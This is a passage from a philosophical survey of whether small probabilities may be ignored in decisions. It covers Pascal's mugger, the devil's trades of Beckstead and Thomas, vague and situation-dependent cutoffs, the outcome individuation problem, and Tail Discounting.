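The simplest proposal would be to ignore any probability smaller than the chance of a flaw. In the example, the cutoff would be 1 in 1,000, so a patient would have to ignore a 1 in 2,000 risk of dying in an operation. The cutoff would also apply to probabilities that people know very well. Ord and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with the observation that nobody could run a lottery if we couldn't predict probabilities below 1 in a million.

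The 1 in a million in the worked case is a floor under the estimate rather than a cutoff, since no report of that quality could justify a much lower estimate. With a floor, we treat the risk as at least 1 in a million, whereas a cutoff in the same place would have us treat any smaller risk as zero. The floor also falls as the evidence improves. If a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the floor drops to 1 in a billion.

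Ord and colleagues do calculate how much risk from error would be acceptable, but their answer depends on the stakes. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the benefits of a collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster contributed by possible errors has to stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. With ten times as many lives at risk, the limit would be ten times lower.

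Razdan proposes that an AI agent ignore any hypothesis less probable than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning, which might have a probability of 10^-10 or less in a well-designed system. As with the collider reports, the difficulty is that if the agent's reasoning has failed, a danger it calculated to be negligible may be much more probable than it thought.

The formula also applies to promised benefits, which helps the mugger. Suppose Pascal admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasons for doubting the Seventh Dimension are mistaken. That alone brings the overall chance of payment up to Monton's cutoff if the chance of payment given such a mistake is at least about 1 in 2 trillion, which Pascal could hardly rule out.

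Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, since nobody can prove that it won't. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two expected losses cancel out. Hiller and Hasan answer the mugger in much the same way. If this reply works, it works for probabilities of any size, which makes a cutoff unnecessary.

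### Ignoring what one knows to be false

Most people who walk away from the mugger would say that they know he is lying, without mentioning a probability. Kosonen uses the name Knowledge-Based Discounting for a rule that takes this literally. An agent who follows it first sets aside every possibility that she knows to be false, and then maximizes expected utility over the rest. Hong has explored the idea as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, and Francis and Kosonen have also written about it. The rule needs no numerical cutoff, because applying it does not require judging how improbable the mugger's story is.

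Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* defends a related permission to ignore outlandish possibilities. It opens with two people who ask a philosopher for pocket change. One promises a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension, and the other is a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. Both are probably lying, but only the first promise requires magic. A person who ignores outlandish stories can therefore dismiss the spell and still consider the warlord's offer, even if they can't easily say how much more likely the warlord is to be telling the truth.

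It is much harder to say what someone knows when the possibilities form a series. If a player in the St. Petersburg game knows that the first heads will come by toss n, and so ignores all longer games, the game is worth about $n to them. They surely don't know that heads will come within three tosses, and it would be odd to deny that they know it will come within a thousand. To price the game, they have to find the smallest n for which they know that heads will come by toss n, so the rule still needs a numerical cutoff.

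A standard condition on knowledge is that it requires a margin for error, and this makes that number impossible to find in advance. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a person who glances into a hall and judges that it holds at least fifty people. If it holds exactly fifty, the person is right but does not know it, because they would have made the same judgment with forty-nine people there and been wrong. Similarly, it seems that the player in the coin game knows heads will come by toss n only if it will in fact come well before then. What they know then depends on how the coin will land, which they can't check before paying.

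Baker uses the margin against people who claim to know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false, but he accepts that we plausibly know that the mugger has no godlike powers. The knowledge rule therefore works better for rejecting a claim outright than for choosing a point on a scale.

The rule may also exclude possibilities that we ought to consider. Comesaña argues in *A Note on Knowledge-First Decision Theory and Practical Adequacy* that it does so if we can know things by generalizing from experience. After thirty years without an accident, a driver may well know that they will get home safely tonight. If so, under the rule they have no reason to fasten their seatbelt.

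Some philosophers would reply that people know less when more is at stake. Someone who knows that they locked the front door may still go back to check before a long holiday. Likewise, the driver may no longer know that tonight's trip will be safe once their life depends on it. But if raising the stakes can make people know less, Pascal will no longer know that the mugger is lying once the mugger promises him enough happy days.

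## Whether any exact cutoff is arbitrary

None of the derivations so far leads to one exact number, because each depends on a choice, such as a period of time, a budget or a run of tails. Critics raise three objections to an exact cutoff: nothing favours the chosen number over the next one, a minute change in probability should not matter so much, and no number separates the gambles people object to from the ones they accept. A good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

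### Why this number and not the next?

Around 1830, John Lubbock and John Elliot Drinkwater Bethune called the cutoff "arbitrary" in *On Probability*, an anonymous English treatise. They noted that Buffon and Condorcet had both looked for risks that people are careless about and had reached very different fractions, and they declined to discuss the matter further. Some library catalogues still credit the treatise to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, according to the *Bibliography of the Works of Augustus De Morgan*, although he corrected the mistake in an 1860 letter, *Authorship of the Treatise on Probability*.

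Lubbock and Drinkwater Bethune did see a use for a personal cutoff. They suggested that each man might find out what risk his own temperament allows him to disregard, and compare it with the very small probabilities that calculations produce. Monton similarly holds that the cutoff is subjective within reason. This view has some force because decision theory already leaves a good deal to the person choosing. It doesn't prescribe how much to enjoy music, and on many accounts it lets one person be more cautious than another. Nobody asks a concertgoer who would pay $40 for a ticket, but not $41, to justify that exact limit. If a readiness to ignore small chances is a trait like caution, an exact cutoff describes a person, who doesn't have to justify choosing it over a slightly higher or lower one.

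A personal cutoff works less well when people have to decide what would be better for everyone. Suppose a health committee has two members, one with Buffon's cutoff and one with Monton's. They can either save ten people for certain or buy a stockpile of medicine that has a 1 in a million chance of saving a hundred million people. The stockpile would save 100 lives in expectation, but the first member counts it as worth nothing, while the second prefers it. Both could be right if they were only saying which option they liked, but they want to know which is better for the public, and a committee member's temperament seems irrelevant to that.

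They can't settle the matter by averaging the two cutoffs either. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, which favours the ten people, but the geometric average, which is more natural for numbers so far apart, is about 1 in 4.5 billion, which favours the stockpile.

A defender could reply that probability discounting is a view about what to choose, not about what is better. Barrett treats decision theory this way, as an account of what a person should choose insofar as they aim to promote value. Each member could then vote according to their own cutoff. Voting may settle the disagreement fairly, but the people who would need the medicine have no say in whose temperament determines the result. Beckstead and Thomas observe that writers on Pascal and the St. Petersburg game have almost always considered self-interest or mere preference. A subjective cutoff is much easier to defend in those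 cases than in moral ones.

### The 5% level and the age of majority

The committee could also adopt a cutoff by agreement, as societies do with other exact lines. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgement suddenly improves at that age. Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Nothing favours 5% over 4% or 6%, and particle physicists use a threshold of about 1 in 3.5 million for claiming a discovery. These lines are arbitrary in just the way that Lubbock and Drinkwater Bethune complained about, but they are useful, so the lack of a reason for an exact number is not enough to reject a cutoff.

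Such conventions work because there is good reason to have some cutoff, and one in roughly the right place provides most of the benefit. A voting age saves officials from judging each voter's maturity. A significance level fixed in advance stops researchers from choosing a standard that suits their results.

A cutoff could have a similar advantage. The mugger succeeds by inventing a prize large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts, and someone who has already adopted a firm rule is harder to persuade. This is a good reason to have a policy about strangers who make extravagant offers, but a weaker reason to ignore a well-measured risk of the same probability when nobody is trying to exploit the rule's absence. A cutoff doesn't save much effort either, because the person still has to estimate the probability to compare it with the cutoff.

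The comparison also fails because falling on the wrong side of a conventional line does limited harm. Somebody who turns 18 the day after an election misses one vote. A result that narrowly misses the 5% level can still appear in print, and later researchers can combine it with their own. But a possibility just below the probability cutoff gets no weight, even if it would kill everybody.

Legislators can also move an age limit if they see that it does more harm than good. A society that tried to choose its probability cutoff this way, by comparing what would happen under different ones, would have to agree on a cutoff before it could use the comparison. The cutoffs would differ mainly in how often a rare disaster would happen under them, and people with different cutoffs disagree about whether a small chance of such a disaster counts at all.

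### Which of the devil's trades to refuse

The devil's offers, which Beckstead and Thomas devised, show how much a cutoff can make depend on a small change in probability. Deal n gives 10^n years of happy life with probability 0.999^n, and otherwise death the same night. These are some of the deals:

| Deal | Happy years | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
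| 693 | 10^693 | just under 1 in 2 |
| 9,205 | 10^9,205 | 1 in 9,993 |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | 1 in 10,003 |
| 35,214 | 10^35,214 | 1 in 1.999 quadrillion |
| 35,215 | 10^35,215 | 1 in 2.001 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

The last chance is about half that of winning the top prize three times in a row in a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49. Yet each deal looks better than the one before, since it offers ten times as many years for a probability only 0.1% lower. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this leaves three options:

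1. Accept every trade, and conclude that the last deal is better than a certain year of life. This is fanaticism, which they call recklessness.
2. Deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored this option at length.
3. Refuse one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.

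A person with a cutoff takes the last option, and the cutoff determines which trade they refuse. With Buffon's cutoff, they keep deal 9,205 and refuse deal 9,206, which would lower their chance of winning by about 1 in 10 million for a prize of ten times as many years. They accepted worse terms in the first trade, which lowered their chance by 1 in 1,000 for the same tenfold gain. They would also refuse deal 9,206 if the devil raised the prize to 10^1,000,000 years. With Monton's cutoff, they refuse deal 35,215, which would lower their chance by only about 1 in 2 quintillion (2 × 10^18).

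Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10^80 lives can count as no better than a chance of creating one life, if the first chance is just below the cutoff and the second is two trillionths of a percent higher, just above it. They find it even harder to accept that a risk of 10^80 lives of misery just below the cutoff counts as no worse than a risk of one such life just above it.

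They also describe a raffle that makes refusing look even worse. If somebody draws the golden ticket, the original machine saves 1,000 people, while an improved machine has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and a 1% chance of saving 999, one fewer than the original.

Beckstead and Thomas give the golden ticket a 1 in 10 chance, but suppose it is 1 in 9,950. The chance of saving 10,000 people is then about 1 in 10,050, and the chance of saving 999 is 1 in 995,000. Under Naive Discounting with Buffon's cutoff, both chances count as zero, so the improved machine is worth nothing. The original machine's chance is still above the cutoff, so on this view the person should keep it. The improvement seems so obvious because it can lose at most one life out of 1,000, unlike the devil's trades.

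### Whether vagueness removes the jump

Barrett replies that we should expect this difficulty with any vague concept. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, but repeating this often enough leaves no heap. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. They disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, a drop of 0.1% never seems to turn a chance that matters into a negligible one, but this doesn't show that every chance matters.

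So Barrett revises the principle behind the devil's trades. In the revised version, a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, as long as the lower probability is still not negligible. The cutoff is vague. Barrett thinks a moral line can easily be vague, and gives the example of how many seconds a parent can look away from a child before being negligent. Lundgren and Stefánsson also discuss vague cutoffs in their paper against ignoring small risks.

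A vague cutoff fits people's reactions well. They accept the early trades, where both chances clearly matter, and refuse to swap a certain year for the last deal, but they can't say where they would stop. Someone who thinks every trade is an improvement has to explain away the refusal of the last deal, and someone with an exact cutoff has to explain why a particular trade is the wrong one. Barrett remarks that Condorcet's exact figure of 1 in 144,768 seems ridiculous.

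This is a good answer to the claim that the sequence forces us into fanaticism, but it is less help to someone deciding which deals to accept. Suppose that chances above 1 in a million clearly matter, that those below 1 in a billion clearly don't, and that everything between is a borderline case. About 6,900 of the devil's deals lie between. The person has to stop at one of them, and whichever it is, they turn down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% relative drop in probability. Barrett could say that they may pick any of them, as shoppers do with equally good tins of soup. But the last borderline deal offers about 10^6,900 times as many years as the first.

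Whether the jump remains depends on what vagueness is. Some philosophers think that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On this view, one of the trades is still wrong, but we can't find out which. Others think that a statement such as "this chance is negligible" can be partly true. A small chance could then lose its weight gradually.

A simple way to remove the jump at the cutoff is to subtract the cutoff from every probability above it and count the rest as zero. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving a hundred million people is worth one life instead of ten thousand. For a prize of fixed size, the value therefore falls smoothly to zero as the chance approaches the cutoff. But this method also gives larger chances too little weight. A 1 in 5,000 risk of death counts for only half as much as it should.

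Someone who follows this rule still stops at deal 9,205, because the next deal's probability is below the cutoff and no number of years makes it worth having. Beckstead and Thomas note that a smoother version of discounting would not change any of their arguments. The weight could instead shrink without ever reaching zero. But they also show that if every chance has some weight and the value of prizes has no limit, a large enough prize will make up for any chance, however small, which is fanaticism again. Gradual weights spread out the jump for a given prize, but they can't avoid both timidity and fanaticism when prizes are unlimited.

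### Cutoffs that depend on the situation

Smith lets the cutoff vary from one lottery to another, so he does not have to defend any single figure. We take this kind of variation for granted with other quantities, such as weight. A gram makes no difference to a cook weighing flour but can be fatal when a pharmacist is weighing a drug, and neither needs a general theory of when a weight is negligible.

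*In Defense of Timidity*, a paper on giving to charities that try to improve the far future, defends a version of this. It compares "tiny probability" with "tall". A man who is six feet tall is tall in the general population and short among professional basketball players, but there are heights at which nobody is tall and heights at which everybody is. A cutoff could likewise move within a fixed range. The example in the paper is a usual cutoff of 1 in a trillion with a range from 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion. Chances below the range never count, and those above it always do. Three rules apply inside it:

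1. A chance below the usual cutoff can count if its expected value is far greater than that of an alternative above the cutoff.
2. Two chances of similar prizes can be treated alike if their probabilities are almost the same.
3. A negligible prize can be ignored even if its probability is above the cutoff.

The paper applies these rules to a case from Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism. One option has a chance exactly at the cutoff of sparing somebody a mosquito bite. Another has a very slightly lower chance of a prize of 10^100. Under a fixed cutoff, the first option is better. Under the range threshold, the bite is negligible and the prize counts, so the person can choose the second option.

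This deals with the jump in the middle of the range, but there is another at the bottom. Take three options:

- **A** has a chance just above 1 in a quadrillion of saving 10^100 people.
- **B** has a chance just below 1 in a quadrillion of saving 10^200 people.
- **C** has a 1 in 500 billion chance of saving one person.

Under the first rule, A's chance counts when A is compared with C, and A is easily better. B's chance never counts because it is below the range, so C is better than B. Yet B's prize is 10^100 times greater than A's, and its chance may be lower than A's by less than a trillionth of a percent.

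The paper similarly accepts that it is reasonable to prefer a chance above the cutoff to save one life over a chance below the range to save humanity. This may well be right when the two chances are far apart, but the lower limit can separate two chances that are almost equal. The range also lets the devil make more trades with someone who would otherwise use a fixed cutoff of 1 in a trillion. With the fixed cutoff, that person stops at deal 27,617. Under the first rule, deal 34,521 can count against deal 27,617, because its chance is still within the range and its expected value is vastly greater. The person can therefore accept about 6,900 more trades.

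A cutoff that varies freely raises a different problem, because the person's choices can depend on how the devil presents the deals. If he offers one deal at a time, the person could set the cutoff for each choice low enough to count both tickets, and would then accept all 50,000. If he shows the whole list at once, they could set one cutoff for the list and stop much earlier. The deals are the same in both cases, so a supporter has to say whether they should be judged separately or together. The pharmacist doesn't have this problem, because the drug's effect on the patient determines how accurately to weigh it. The corresponding standard for probabilities would be the size of the possible loss, which we are supposed to disregard under probability discounting.

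### Gambles just above the cutoff

Even if an exact cutoff is well justified and the jump is acceptable, the cutoff might still exclude the wrong gambles. Beckstead and Thomas consider a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. If there is no limit to how good a prize can be, then for any sure good there is a prize so great that a 0.0011% chance of winning it (about 1 in 91,000) is better. For example, a person should give up saving a million people for certain in exchange for a 1 in 91,000 chance of saving 100 billion, which is worth about 1.1 million lives in expectation. Anyone who objects to the gamble at 1 in 100,000 is unlikely to accept it at 1 in 91,000.

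They conclude that any cutoff either allows some objectionable gambles or excludes some unobjectionable ones. This objection applies whatever the exact figure, and it doesn't assume that nearby probabilities should be treated similarly.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest in a note that a vague cutoff might help, since it is also vague which gambles are objectionable. It would help if all the clearly objectionable gambles were clearly below the cutoff, but they don't seem to be. If a 1 in a million chance of death is worth a simple precaution, the borderline probabilities must all be below 1 in a million. Deal 9,205, with its chance of about 1 in 10,000, is then clearly above the cutoff, but most people would think it mad to give up a certain year of life for it.

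A supporter could say that a cutoff was never meant to explain every refusal, and that something else is wrong with deal 9,205. Perhaps additional years become less valuable once a life is long enough. But this explains refusing the deal whatever the prize only if no number of years is worth more than 9,993 times the certain year. Any deal with a lower chance would then also be worth less than the certain year, even to somebody with no cutoff, so the limit on value would already rule out every deal the cutoff was meant to exclude.

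Barrett also argues that such a limit is wrong for moral choices, because each additional happy life matters as much as the last. A limit on value can even favour long shots. Suppose you are almost certain that the world contains 10 billion happy people, but there is a 1 in 10^18 chance that you are the only one. You must choose between adding 10^60 lives if the world is large and adding one life if it is small. If 10 billion lives are already close enough to the limit, the 10^60 extra lives add almost nothing, so on this view you should choose the tiny chance of adding one. Probability discounting avoids this result and also excludes the least probable of the devil's deals. Both are advantages over a limit on value, even if discounting permits many gambles that people would refuse.

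### Whether fanaticism is the lesser cost

Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism. As Barrett reports, he thinks that a person who rejects it is "absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability". He also considers the common reaction to long shots poor evidence, because people are known to reason badly about small chances. Beckstead and Thomas, who find both fanaticism and timidity implausible, add that very large prizes are hard to imagine. In real life, a person given such an offer would also suspect a trick or doubt their own judgment, and these doubts may affect how they judge cases that assume the doubts away. If the devil's chances were exact and his word completely reliable, accepting the trades might be reasonable.

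Wilkinson's case doesn't rest only on the devil's sequence. He and others also argue that whoever rejects fanaticism has to let distant events affect their choices. Barrett illustrates this with five equally likely states, and the table shows the number of happy lives in each:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
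| Lives in a distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gamble plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the galaxy included, the sure thing leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives and the gamble leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000, with each outcome equally likely. Nearly every decision theory ranks the gamble higher, because it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach a very large one. This principle is called stochastic dominance. But our choice has no effect on the galaxy. If the galaxy should make no difference to what we choose, the gamble must also be better than the sure thing without it. The example uses a chance of 1 in 5 to keep the table small, but the same construction works for a chance of any size.

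This argument is a bigger problem for supporters of a cutoff than the complaint about exact numbers. Making the cutoff vague, personal or dependent on the situation doesn't answer it, because it applies as long as there is one gamble they clearly refuse. They have to either reject stochastic dominance or let the galaxy affect their choice.

Barrett replies that fanatics can't keep both principles either, relying on a result in Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Suppose W is a St. Petersburg game that creates 2^n happy lives if the first heads comes on toss n. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. An extra coin toss determines how X and Y are paired. If it lands heads, X creates one life, and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. This gives X and Y the required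 probabilities. But together they always create twice as many lives as W, the same number as if W happened both here and in the distant galaxy.

If distant events never mattered, W in both places would have to be better than X here and Y there, because W is better than either X or Y. Yet the two arrangements create the same number of lives however the coins land. So if value has no limit, stochastic dominance is inconsistent with the principle that distant events never matter. Barrett concludes that every view faces this problem and that it is no reason to prefer fanaticism, which is itself extremely counterintuitive.

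Fanatics can avoid the conflict by restricting the principle about distant events to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument for fanaticism still works. Kosonen, quoting Russell, asks what could justify the restriction. The reason for the principle was that faraway events we can't affect are irrelevant, and this has nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has. The restricted principle may still be true, but it has lost much of its support.

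Fanaticism has its own drawbacks even without this problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite good. Wilkinson thinks these drawbacks are less serious than those of rejecting fanaticism, while Barrett thinks they are more serious. Russell is unpersuaded by the two arguments for fanaticism he examines, but says he does not know whether it is true.

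## What the cutoff is applied to

Someone who prefers a cutoff to fanaticism still has to specify what the cutoff applies to. The same danger can fall above the cutoff under one description and below it under another, so the number alone doesn't determine what to ignore.

### A century or an hour

Kosonen illustrates the difficulty with asteroids. On one estimate that Kosonen cites, the chance that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years is about 1 in 15 billion. This is well above Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, so a person who uses that cutoff should take the danger into account. But the person could also list extinction by asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 as an outcome of its own, and do the same for every other hour. A century has 876,600 hours. If the risk is spread evenly over them, the chance for each hour is

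1/(15 × 10^9 × 876,600) ≈ 7.6 × 10^-17,

or about 1 in 13 quadrillion, which is below the cutoff. Under Naive Discounting, the person would strike out each of the 876,600 outcomes in turn and conclude that there is no danger, although nothing about the asteroids has changed.

If we describe outcomes in enough detail, all of them have negligible probabilities, and no level of detail seems correct. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. A government planning a defence system may need to consider the risk over a century, while somebody deciding whether to go down to a shelter this afternoon may need to consider it over an hour.

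### Three missile tests

Barrington argues that ignoring improbable states of the world always makes decisions depend on how the possibilities are divided. In his examples, military commanders want to test a missile but have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Every test carries some risk of killing them, so the commanders can go ahead only if they may ignore small risks. Their cutoff is a probability of 0.003.

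- **Boris** has a missile with a 0.004 chance of going astray and killing 100 people. This is above the cutoff, so he may not test it.
- **Doris** has a missile with the same 0.004 chance of going astray, but it would hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 people. Each disaster has a chance of 0.002, so she ignores both and may test the missile.

Barrington points out that Boris and Doris each describe their own situation correctly, so the problem is not a badly chosen description. If there were enough different buildings, Doris could ignore a disaster that was almost certain to happen.

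A natural reply is to lower the cutoff when there are more possibilities, so that Doris's would be half of Boris's. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a 0.0029 chance of going astray. This is just below the cutoff of 0.003, so he may test it. Somebody then offers him one of 400 different prizes if the test succeeds, each with a chance of about 0.0025. If the cutoff stays at 0.003, Morris has to ignore every possible result of the test. If he lowers it far enough to count the prizes, the accident counts as well, so merely adding a reward makes the test forbidden.

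Ignoring a state also affects every option that depends on it. In another of Barrington's cases, you have promised not to play the trumpet while your housemate is at home, and there is a 1 in 365 chance that he is home tonight. A cutoff of 1 in 350 lets you ignore that chance and play. A rich friend then offers you a billion dollars if the housemate is at home, in return for a penny if he isn't. The bet has an expected value of about $2.7 million, but you turn it down because you have set the chance of winning to zero.

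You could use a different cutoff for each act, ignoring the housemate when you consider playing but not when you consider the bet. Barrington replies that a single act can involve both playing and betting. If picking up the gold trumpet also means accepting the bet, any cutoff low enough to include the billion dollars also includes the broken promise.

### A lottery in which every result is improbable

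Some gambles consist entirely of improbable results, even without dividing outcomes into hours or buildings. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random between −1 and some large number. If the largest number is 19,998, there are 20,000 equally likely results. The worst result costs the player a dollar and the average prize is $9,998.50, so the game is clearly worth playing. With Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, however, every result is too improbable to count, so the player ignores them all and has no probabilities left to rescale.

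The player could instead limit the total probability they ignore to 1 in 10,000, which allows them to drop two results. Pruss objects that this limit doesn't determine which two to drop. The choice hardly matters in this game, because dropping the two lowest numbers raises the average by only a dollar. But if the highest number paid a billion dollars, that result would add about $50,000 to the average, and the value of the game would depend mainly on whether the player dropped it.

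### Grouping outcomes by their value

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. Somebody who is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple would then add the two chances together before comparing the total with the cutoff. This works well for differences that don't matter, such as the colour of the lorry that might run somebody over.

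Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't work for the asteroid. If extinction comes an hour later, 8 billion people each live an hour longer, which adds up to about 900,000 years of life. Extinction at two o'clock is therefore slightly better than extinction at one o'clock, so the two remain separate outcomes. Kosonen calls the result absurd, because a person could then ignore extinction however likely it was. Grouping doesn't help with Pruss's game either, because no two results pay the same amount. One could count nearly equal values as equal, but somebody would have to decide how close they must be.

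The person could also lower the cutoff until some outcomes count. A cutoff of 1 in 20,000 would be low enough for Pruss's game. But no cutoff above zero is low enough for Kosonen's case of a dart thrown at a board, where each point gives a different utility and the chance of hitting any exact point is zero. Kosonen allows that such cases may be rare in practice.

Even when there are only a few outcomes, grouping them by value can make an improvement look like a loss. Kosonen compares two options using a cutoff of 3%. Option A gives a 50% chance of $10, a 1% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Option B is the same, except that in one case, which has a 1% chance, it pays $100 instead of $10. B therefore never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the chance of winning $100 is below the cutoff in both options (1% in A and 2% in B), so that outcome is ignored and the remaining probabilities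 are rescaled. A is then worth 50/99 × $10, or about $5.05, and B is worth 49/98 × $10, or $5. B is valued lower because the larger prize moves 1% of the probability from an outcome that is included to one that is ignored.

### Tail Discounting

Beckstead and Thomas suggested a rule that avoids these results. It applies the cutoff to the two ends of the whole range of outcomes, which statisticians call the tails. In Kosonen's version, a person values an option as follows:

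1. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Starting with the worst, remove outcomes until the probability removed equals the cutoff. If the last outcome has more probability than is needed, remove only part of it.
3. Do the same starting with the best.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they again add up to one.
5. Calculate the expected utility from these probabilities. If two options come out equal, compare their ordinary expected utilities.

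Suppose that an option has five possible outcomes and the cutoff is 5%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple:

| Utility | Probability | After removing 5% from each end | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| −10 | 23% | 20% | 22.2% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 32% | 30% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary expected utility is 284.1, and most of this comes from the 3% chance of 10,000. Under Tail Discounting it is

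(20% × −10 + 40% × 0 + 30% × 20) / 90% ≈ 4.44.

Naive Discounting gives a similar answer, 4.32. But suppose the outcome worth 20 is one of eight equally good gifts, each with a 4% chance. If the person lists the gifts separately, each has a probability below the cutoff, so Naive Discounting removes them all and gives about −3.65. Tail Discounting still gives 4.44, because the gifts are next to each other in the ordering and it removes the same 5% from each end however many there are. If some gifts were slightly better than others, the result would change only slightly.

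Tail Discounting avoids the dependence on how possibilities are divided in all three missile tests, although Barrington calls that dependence inescapable. For both Boris and Doris, the deaths have a total probability of 0.004 and the rule removes only the worst 0.003, so some chance of killing civilians remains and neither may test. The rule removes Morris's entire 0.0029 chance of killing civilians, whether or not there are prizes. Barrington's objection is therefore strong against rules that check outcomes or states one at a time, but not against every way of ignoring small probabilities.

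The rule also ranks Kosonen's options A and B correctly. Both are worth about $5.11 once the tails are removed, and B wins on the tiebreak in the fifth step. But the rule still gives the wrong answer in the golden-ticket raffle. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 9,950 chance of drawing the ticket, it removes nearly all the good outcomes of both machines. This leaves the same small chance of saving 1,000 people with the original machine and 999 with the improved one, so the person keeps the original. More generally, mixing a gamble with others can push any of its probabilities below any cutoff, and Kosonen shows that this exposes even people who use Tail Discounting to a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

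Pruss himself proposes trimming extreme values instead of removing outcomes. The person finds the level that the result exceeds with a probability of at most half the cutoff, and lowers every better result to that level. They then raise the worst results in the same way. In the lottery with 20,000 results, this changes $19,998 to $19,997 and −$1 to $0, and the average stays the same.

Pruss would trim whole policies as well as single decisions. Somebody who lives forever and refuses the same small chance of a huge benefit every day will almost surely miss out on an enormous amount. If they instead consider the policy of always accepting, the chance of winning at least once is too large to be trimmed. Smith and Monton make the same change of unit when they judge similar choices together.

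### Why extinction may stay in the middle

Under Tail Discounting, a very improbable outcome still counts if it lies in the middle of the range from worst to best. Kosonen applies this to human extinction in the near future. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future even worse than extinction, perhaps one in which most people live in misery for centuries, and a 98% chance of one that is better. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 removes the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of futures. Extinction by asteroid is in neither group, so it counts in full, even though its probability is 1 in 15 billion. This is true whether one considers the whole century or one hour of it.

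An optimist could reach the opposite conclusion from the same cutoff. If the optimist thinks that nothing could be worse than extinction and that its total probability from all causes is 1 in 20,000, extinction lies entirely in the bottom tail and is ignored. A pessimist who sees a 1% chance of something worse has to count extinction. The two agree on how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, so it is strange that their beliefs about other disasters should determine whether they count it.

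Whether Tail Discounting ignores a promised reward also depends on where the reward ranks among the possible outcomes. Kosonen points out that someone who thinks they have a reasonable chance of going to Heaven cannot use Tail Discounting to dismiss the mugger, because an outcome at least as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days is already likely enough to count.

They could avoid this by applying the cutoff to the changes an option makes compared with doing nothing. A gain as large as the one the mugger promises is improbable whatever they believe about Heaven, so they can refuse to pay. But a donation with a tiny chance of preventing extinction would then also count for nothing, even if extinction were quite likely.

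### Cibinel's dilemma

People who ignore small probabilities need a way to separate the improbable outcomes they should ignore from those they shouldn't, such as the results of Pruss's lottery. This need leads to a dilemma between fanatical verdicts and cyclic preferences, which Cibinel (2023) sets out in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. Cibinel argues that Tail Discounting faces the same dilemma.

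*Against Anti-Fanaticism* uses an example based on Tarsney (2023) to show how Tail Discounting can lead to fanatical choices. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a wonderful future with 10^30 happy lives. You can either save a million people for certain or raise the chance of the wonderful future by 1 in a quadrillion, which adds a quadrillion lives in expectation. Because both possible futures are about equally likely, neither lies wholly in a tail, and the tiny increase counts at least as much as it would without a cutoff. Tail Discounting therefore implies that you should let the million people die, whether the cutoff is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2 quadrillion, or even 1 in 10.

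A supporter could reply that a small increase in a large probability is different from a tiny chance of success. Tarsney notes that voters usually face the first, since their candidate already has some chance of winning and one vote raises it slightly. Few people think it mad to vote for the sake of that increase. But Tarsney expects anyone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one to object equally to giving it up for a tiny increase in the probability of the vast one, and this seems right when the sure benefit is saving a million lives.

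To avoid such choices, a person could ignore any difference between two options that has a probability below the cutoff. This can lead to cycles. Kosonen gives an example with a cutoff of 2% and a random number from 1 to 100:

- **A** pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- **B** pays $10 for certain.
- **C** pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

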